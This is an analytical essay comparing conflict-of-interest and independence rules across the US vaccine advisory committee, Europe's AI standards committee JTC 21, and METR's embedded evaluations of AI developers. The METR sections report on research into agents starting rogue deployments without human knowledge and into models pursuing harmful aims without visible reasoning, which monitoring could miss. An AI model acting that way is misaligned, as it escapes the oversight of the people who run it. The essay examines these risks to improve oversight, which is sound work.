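The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled on three matters, which Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, describes:

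- Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving. Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people.
- He set aside votes that the new committee had taken, including those on hepatitis B and COVID-19 shots.
- He blocked a decision by the CDC in January to reduce the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. CIDRAP gives the reduction as from 17 to 11.

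The ruling is a preliminary injunction (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026), so it applies while the case continues. The legal objection to the appointees concerned balance and qualifications. Even if Kennedy had been right about the old members' conflicts of interest, he would still have had to choose suitable replacements.

The government appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing in Boston on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left ACIP without enough members to issue recommendations, because a court might block any new appointees too. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the block protected public health. Some of the three appeals judges doubted that Murphy had explained the block properly. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know what harm it was meant to address. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees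 Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one judge could not tell what legal authority the block rested on.

The hearing is the latest reported step in the case. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings since the March order and seemed likely to cancel another planned for 21 to 23 October. Murphy's order undid the new committee's votes but did not create a working committee. The longer ACIP goes without meeting, the harder it becomes to update advice on flu shots and other vaccines.

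Kennedy's rewritten charter for the committee, which appeared after Murphy's ruling, changes the qualifications for members and widens the committee's focus beyond vaccines. A spokeswoman for Kennedy's department said it clarified the committee's role and would improve transparency and accountability. Richard Hughes, the paediatricians' lawyer, called it an attempt to make things look better on paper. A requirement for expertise offers limited protection if the official who appoints the members can also redefine their qualifications. A court can still ask whether the panel is balanced, but it has to judge that against a purpose the same official has written.

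Vaccine policy has continued to change without the committee. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for children to receive their shots at separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). The committee in that title is a different one, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which last met in 2024.

Even a panel with good rules on members' finances can stop working if the official in charge does not appoint members or let them meet. A third panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, decides which preventive care, such as cancer screening, insurers must cover at no cost. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine reported that the task force barred anyone whose income from expert testimony or similar work exceeded $10,000 a year. The task force normally meets three times a year, but Roy (2026) reported in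 *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* that it had not met for a year when Kennedy named eight new members to the 16-member panel in September 2026.

### Who should appoint and dismiss members

There are good reasons to give an elected government some control over appointments. Vaccine recommendations affect public spending, and voters can remove a government that appoints a bad panel. Experts who choose their own successors may become a closed group that overlooks its shared mistakes. The European Society of Cardiology, which answered to no minister, took almost three years after Poldermans's dismissal to revise its guideline.

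The American arrangement is vulnerable because one official could dismiss every member at once and then choose all the replacements. Staggered terms would slow this down, but only if the law also limited early dismissal. If 17 members served four years each, about four seats would become vacant every year, and a new secretary would need more than two years to appoint a majority. However, a government that inherited a poor panel would also have to keep it for longer.

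Professional societies are an alternative source of advice. AAP (2026) describes how the American Academy of Pediatrics makes its own vaccine recommendations. A society's recommendations do not depend on who is health secretary, but its members may have interests of their own. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, doctors can have a conflict if much of their income comes from a service the guideline covers. Societies may also take money from companies, as the organisers of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign did. If a society and the government disagree, parents have to decide which to trust.

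A better arrangement would separate the decision about conflicts from the choice of members. The Guidelines International Network's oversight committee is a starting point, especially if some of its members come from outside the organisation. The committee could examine each alleged conflict, publish its findings and decide whether the member should sell shares, withdraw from certain votes or leave. The minister would still fill the vacancies, but from a list of candidates the committee had checked against the same written criteria. A minister who believed that all 17 members had serious conflicts would then have to show this for each one.

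Critics could easily make the same accusation against AI evaluators, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anyone who wants to replace an evaluator on those grounds should have to show that the replacement has fewer ties and enough skill to do the work.

Courts can enforce such rules. In France, judges can strike down advice from the national health authority if the people who produced it did not properly disclose and manage their interests, and anyone who hides a relevant interest can be imprisoned for up to five years. But a court usually acts after a panel has voted. The American committee had changed several recommendations before Murphy's ruling, and some families will have made decisions about their children's vaccines in the meantime. An oversight committee could have examined the replacements before they took their seats,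 if the secretary did not also control its membership.

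## The committee writing Europe's AI standards

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes Europe's AI standards, detailed rules that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that coordinate product standards across Europe, set up the committee in 2021. Companies, universities and campaign groups decide for themselves whether to send people, who join through their national standards bodies. Nobody has the power to choose every member, whereas a single official chose the whole panel in the American vaccine dispute.

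### Presumption of conformity

The Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, use representative data and make human oversight possible. Lawmakers left the details to standards, including how much bias is too much and when a remaining risk is "acceptable".

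In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how a standard gains legal force. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, which is called presumption of conformity. A company may use another method but must then show that the method meets the Act's requirements.

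A standard is therefore a form of endorsement, even though JTC 21 never examines a product. The committee approves a procedure in advance, and every company that follows it gets the legal benefit. Most providers of high-risk systems then assess their own compliance. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the Act requires an outside certifier to examine the system unless the provider has followed the relevant standards in full.

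In *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warns that a company can follow every required procedure and still cause harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on processes and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

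JTC 21's work for the Act does not cover general-purpose models such as Claude. Their developers can follow a separate, voluntary code of practice.

### How the committee drafts a standard

| Stage | What happens | Who decides whether to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards on particular topics | CEN and CENELEC |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text | The group's convenor, who judges whether there is consensus |
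| Public enquiry | National standards bodies vote on the draft and send comments | The national bodies |
| Formal Vote | National bodies vote on the revised text | The national bodies, by weighted vote |
| Citation | The Commission checks the text against the Act | The Commission |

Consensus means that no important party still firmly opposes a major part of the text, even if not everyone agrees. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, the convenor assesses whether there is consensus, with the working group's agreement, before the draft moves on.

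Working group members speak for themselves or their employers, but only national bodies vote on the draft. Each body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a participating country can comment during the public enquiry without joining the national body. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads JTC 21's group on widening participation.

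The work soon fell behind schedule. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group that finishes each draft and sends it to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry goes well, CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote and hold any comments for the next edition.

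This saves time but makes the public enquiry much less useful to outsiders. A consumer group that spots a flaw at that stage can change the first edition only by persuading enough national bodies to reject the whole draft. Several members of the technical committee warned that the change could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the policies, checks and records a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards. A company that follows it can claim presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for its other duties.

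The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The committee therefore has more time to finish the other standards, which weakens the case for cutting short the public's chance to change them.

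### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people, of whom 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

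The researchers could not confirm every membership, and the Commission put the total at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members and all 143 people identified were among them, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Consultants may have more reason than civil servants to advertise this work online, which would make the business share look too high, although the researchers saw no reason to expect bias in who mentioned the committee.

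The Commission has given conflicting accounts of how much of the committee comes from industry. In January 2025, it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based the second answer on a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or some consultants may have counted as independents. Outsiders cannot easily check because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

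A few of the national committees publish their membership, so the evidence about them is firmer. More than half the members of the French and British AI committees come from industry, as do 30 of the 52 Dutch members. Civil society makes up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. The national committees also matter more than the working groups in one respect, because they decide how their countries vote.

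Large companies can join several national committees at once. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the rules required them to present their national committee's agreed position. A headcount may understate the influence of companies that can pay staff to do this work. An officer on one national committee said about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

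But companies have not always got their way. Some wanted to base the European quality management standard on an existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it treated risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what fitted and wrote the rest itself. The dispute delayed work by more than a year, but it shows that a determined minority and an active regulator can change the outcome.

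### The case for industry and the cost for everyone else

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. Those are good reasons to include companies, but they do not explain why one company should have a voice in several countries. CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public, citing a public website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

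Taking part requires a lot of money and time. National bodies charge membership fees, experts usually pay for their own travel, and one nonprofit needed nine months to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described attending meetings and collecting feedback as a full-time job. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those for AI. The Commission says EU money covers most of these organisations' costs but accepts that they still struggle with the length of the process.

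A representative of Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

### How its rules compare with those of a medical panel

Medical panel members are supposed to judge evidence impartially, while members of a standards committee negotiate on behalf of different interests. A Microsoft engineer who argues for Microsoft's preferred wording is playing the expected role. But the resulting standards can affect job applicants, patients and others who had no part in the negotiation, so it is reasonable to compare JTC 21's practices with the rules that medicine uses to protect patients.

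Medical panels usually publish their members' interests, but JTC 21's platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and consultants do not have to name their clients publicly. CEN-CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* commits participants to policies on patents, competition and copyright. The patent policy asks them to disclose patents that other companies would have to use to follow the standard, which are only one kind of financial interest. The code also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer.

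CEN and CENELEC have asked for more in an internal planning project, whose *Strategy 2030 Project Code of Conduct* requires participants to declare actual and potential conflicts of interest and set aside their companies' positions.

Medical rules also limit the number or role of members with conflicts, but JTC 21 has no such cap. EU law requires standards organisations to encourage participation by groups such as small businesses and consumers, but it does not set a maximum share for companies whose products the standards will cover. The Ombudsman asked whether JTC 21 could adopt the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission replied that this would shut out AI providers and the expertise the committee needs.

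That is a good argument against a total ban, but medical panels have other options, such as letting conflicted experts speak but not vote. In Europe's system, such a rule would have to apply to the national committees, where members settle their country's vote. Disclosure would exclude nobody, but the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing membership lists or working documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business. The two bodies sell standards, so free drafts could cost them money, but it is hard to see how a list of names would.

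None of the drafting stages includes a systematic search for studies. In CEN's rules, "systematic review" means a periodic check on whether an existing standard needs revision. Shrishak said drafting often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions, which gives an advantage to companies that already have internal policies to submit. A guideline panel would first ask whether a proposed bias test reduces discrimination in practice. Good studies may not exist for many such questions, but the committee could say so and mark the requirement as based on expert judgement.

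In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and the way the standards fitted together. The Commission uses a checklist to assess whether requirements are clear, match the law and allow repeatable tests. These are useful checks, but a requirement could pass them all without any evidence that it prevents harm.

Outsiders also have little access to the committee's reasons. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, and the public cannot read JTC 21's minutes. In 2024, the EU's highest court recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, comments or minutes. A company can therefore read what a standard requires but may be unable to find out which alternatives the committee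 rejected, or why.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy and the balance of members. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission in a decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision is about the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

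### Two scientific panels with a different job

The United Nations chose a different model for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

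Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, twice as many as the UN panel would allow from one organisation. JTC 21 is several times larger than the panel, so the comparison is imperfect, but a similar limit would make it harder for one company to be represented through several countries.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and leads a group of independent writers. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. The report names its contributors and their affiliations so readers can look for possible conflicts, though affiliations don't cover consulting fees or shares. Bengio also helped lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose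 models, which is relevant if the report assesses measures that the code recommends.

Both panels summarise research for governments, and neither certifies products. If the UN panel found that a test for bias worked well, a company using the test would gain no legal protection from that finding. JTC 21's standards can give companies that protection, yet the committee discloses less about its members than either panel does. It could partly make up for the lack of an evidence review in its own procedure by using the panels' findings when it revises its standards.

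## METR and other outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR examines companies' AI models, while JTC 21 approves procedures without examining any models. From August to October 2026, some METR staff worked at Anthropic. A year earlier, METR had mostly read Anthropic's documents and asked questions about them. Anthropic has since given up the right to block reports by METR's embedded team, but it can still remove evidence from those reports. In November 2026, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

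### The first review, in October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including passages it planned to withhold from the public, and a draft of the review by Anthropic's own staff. METR also saw sample data from earlier tests for harmful behaviour and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's autonomy threshold.

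METR then drew up an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Readers can see the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on harmful aims without first reasoning about them in writing, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, which fell to 3 significant and 9 minor in the final version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

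Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's report. METR considered how much the company had withheld, whether its reasons were good, whether it had fairly balanced them against the public's interest, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the final report that it had shown METR an estimate of how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4.

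Readers therefore had an assurance from someone who had compared both versions. METR could also check some claims against its own measurements of the tasks Claude models can complete. It depended on Anthropic's answers for much of the rest, and it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

### A report that companies could not veto

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started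 small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response.

The companies could also limit what the public learned by withdrawing. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR saying so. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether another took part and withdrew, because there is no registry like those for drug trials.

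METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It accepted many redactions without pushing back because it wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but does not offer the exercise as an assurance of safety. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

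### How Anthropic's rights varied in 2026

Anthropic's control over METR's work did not shrink steadily from one publication to the next.

| METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March | Block publication | Allowed it |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withdraw silently, or redact its non-public information | Stayed in the pilot |
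| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final wording |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, October | Block publication or redact any part | Neither, though METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Assessment of how fast AI research is speeding up, November | Redact non-public information | Removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative |

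The editing right in September arose because METR wrote the summary as part of Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) discloses this at the top of the version on its website and adds that nobody paid it for the work.

That summary also shows how much an independent evaluation can depend on the developer. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days.

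### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic had announced better terms for evaluators before METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. But Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the old terms, so Anthropic could still have vetoed their review.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. This agreement may not last long, because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

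The internal version of the Risk Report contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A year earlier, in 2025, METR had found that the passages withheld at that time made little difference to a reader.

Anthropic let this criticism appear, which counts in its favour. Jurkovic and colleagues state that none of their conclusions changed during the company's review. Still, reviewers who know about a veto may write a milder first draft, and outsiders cannot detect that.

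A veto can also mislead readers even if every published review is accurate. If an evaluator finds serious problems in 4 of 10 reviews and the developer blocks 3 of those 4, readers see only 7 reviews, 1 of them critical. The share with serious problems then appears to be 14% when it is really 40%. A right to redact cannot cause this error because readers still learn that the review exists and what it concluded.

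### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

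Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some details could help malicious users and others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

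Using four organisations makes OpenAI less dependent on any one evaluator's opinion, but agreeing the scope gives the company a say in which questions outsiders examine. Delays can also make findings less useful. If a company asks an assessor to wait three months, the model may no longer be its most capable by the time anyone reads the findings.

Even an evaluator with wide access has to choose what to examine. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report covered misalignment and automated research but not the section on chemical and biological weapons, which was the most serious part of the document according to a news report. In that section, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon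 filters off*. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed the report might wrongly assume that METR checked this section too.

Access also does not guarantee good judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

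### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

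*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks:

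| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

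The evidence that progress has sped up at all is stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled. Under GRADE, reviewers would lower their rating for imprecision only for the claim of doubling, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 lies entirely above 1 but includes values on both sides of 2. Indirectness is a problem for both claims, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and real research has few of those.

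METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and the effects simply add up, the models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help:

1 + (2 − 1) × (1 − 0.80) = 1.2

Press summaries dropped some of these qualifications. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, introduces the finding with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

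METR published a second document on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. METR had the company's internal data for this review, whereas earlier in the year it had to judge the risk of automated research largely from a survey of 16 employees and its own tests.

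That access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

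The public wording accurately described Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close the estimate was to 2. That figure mattered because Anthropic had based its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, partly on finding no sustained doubling caused by AI. An outside reviewer who saw only the public report could not have spotted the omission.

### What the redactions removed

The November assessment opens by stating that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

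In 2025 Anthropic redacted its own report and METR could tell readers whether the missing passages mattered, but in November 2026 Anthropic redacted METR's report. To limit the damage, METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

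Anthropic's reason for redacting is serious. If a laboratory has found ways to speed up its research, publishing them could help its competitors do the same, and faster progress is the danger METR was investigating. But redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial position, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it served safety. By METR's account, Anthropic's right to redact covered any non-public information, which would include nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns from internal data and interviews.

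The redactions are a bigger problem because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about how to combine conflicting signs, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have had to trust METR to report it accurately.

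A second evaluator could reduce that dependence by studying the same private evidence and reaching its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have some reassurance without Anthropic publishing anything more. Systematic reviewers in medicine often assess trials this way.

### Who pays for evaluations

Most published tests of advanced models come from the companies that make them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, identifies who ran each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and who funded those evaluators. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166, or roughly two per card, came from outside. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps evaluate it.

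The study found that funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would produce. This is not very surprising, because few organisations can do the work and funders that care about AI safety would naturally support several of them. Concentration still matters, because evaluators that disagree with one major funder may have few others to turn to.

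The study could map only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. It counts evaluations without measuring their quality, and a careful internal test can be more informative than a hurried outside one. It also draws on system cards, whereas METR published its November assessment on its own website. The 68% therefore describes what developers choose to cite when they release a model, and is a less reliable guide to how much outside scrutiny exists.

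METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. The companies do give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell use of their models. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. For the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data.

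Free access to a model under test is hard to avoid, much as a clinical trial often needs the manufacturer to supply the drug. Free tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them. METR could separate the two by publishing the value of what it receives from each company and how it used the tokens.

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, but on different terms. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

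### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Disclosing funding late can damage trust in a test even if the test is sound. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved around 2%.

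Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from naming the company sooner. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying or who would see their work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train models on them was only verbal.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. But other scientists had to take its word for it, and they would have read the o3 result more cautiously if they had known about the arrangement. Epoch acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about it. It later published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions it would not share with the company. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December,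 and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, so the gap does not show that the original figure was wrong.

FrontierMath's problems could be used to check both results, because a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. METR's judgement that a risk is "low" can't be checked this way, so readers have more reason to care who made it and what ties those people have.

### The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic

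In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, so METR's staff know they may lose access if they cause too much trouble.

Gyges also argues that METR is far too small for the job. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Probably few of METR's employees evaluate models directly. The November assessment supports Gyges's point. A team equivalent to two and a half people took eleven weeks to investigate one question, and a team of that size could not monitor a whole company.

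The third objection concerns money and personal ties. Gyges thinks the tokens that METR accepts are worth millions of dollars, and also traces a more distant connection:

- Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder once called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic.
- It funded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation in which METR began.
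- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.
- METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded.

Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. Gyges also accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving. The chain of funding is weak evidence of influence, and resembles the links between Purdue and WHO's advisers.

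The social ties that METR has disclosed are harder to dismiss. Gyges notes that in accounting, such ties between an auditor's managers and the client would also matter. People are reluctant to accuse their friends of carelessness. They may also share their friends' assumptions about which dangers are realistic, and this could affect a review even if every reviewer tried to be strict.

METR's published reviews include criticisms that a reviewer who simply wanted to please Anthropic would have left out. METR wrote that Anthropic's case was far from adequate, that the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that its models might already have crossed a warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in every review. An evaluator with no ties to the company might have agreed too, or might have refused to endorse a conclusion that rested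 on such weak arguments.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Readers would then learn what ties exist, but not whether those ties have changed any of METR's judgements. METR could also keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off the team that works there. Its growing budget could help it find replacements.

Neither step would let METR order Anthropic to delay a model, hand over documents or correct a misleading statement. METR's only real power is to publish, so the terms on vetoes and redactions matter a great deal.

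The wider field has similar problems. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science (Huo 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). More independence would not resolve the questions about the science.

### The case for open evidence

Cotra recommends publishing the evidence, which would make evaluators' judgement matter less. Readers would need to trust only that an evaluator was not lying.

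It would also expose lenient evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, readers might not be able to tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, and a company that wanted an easy review could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

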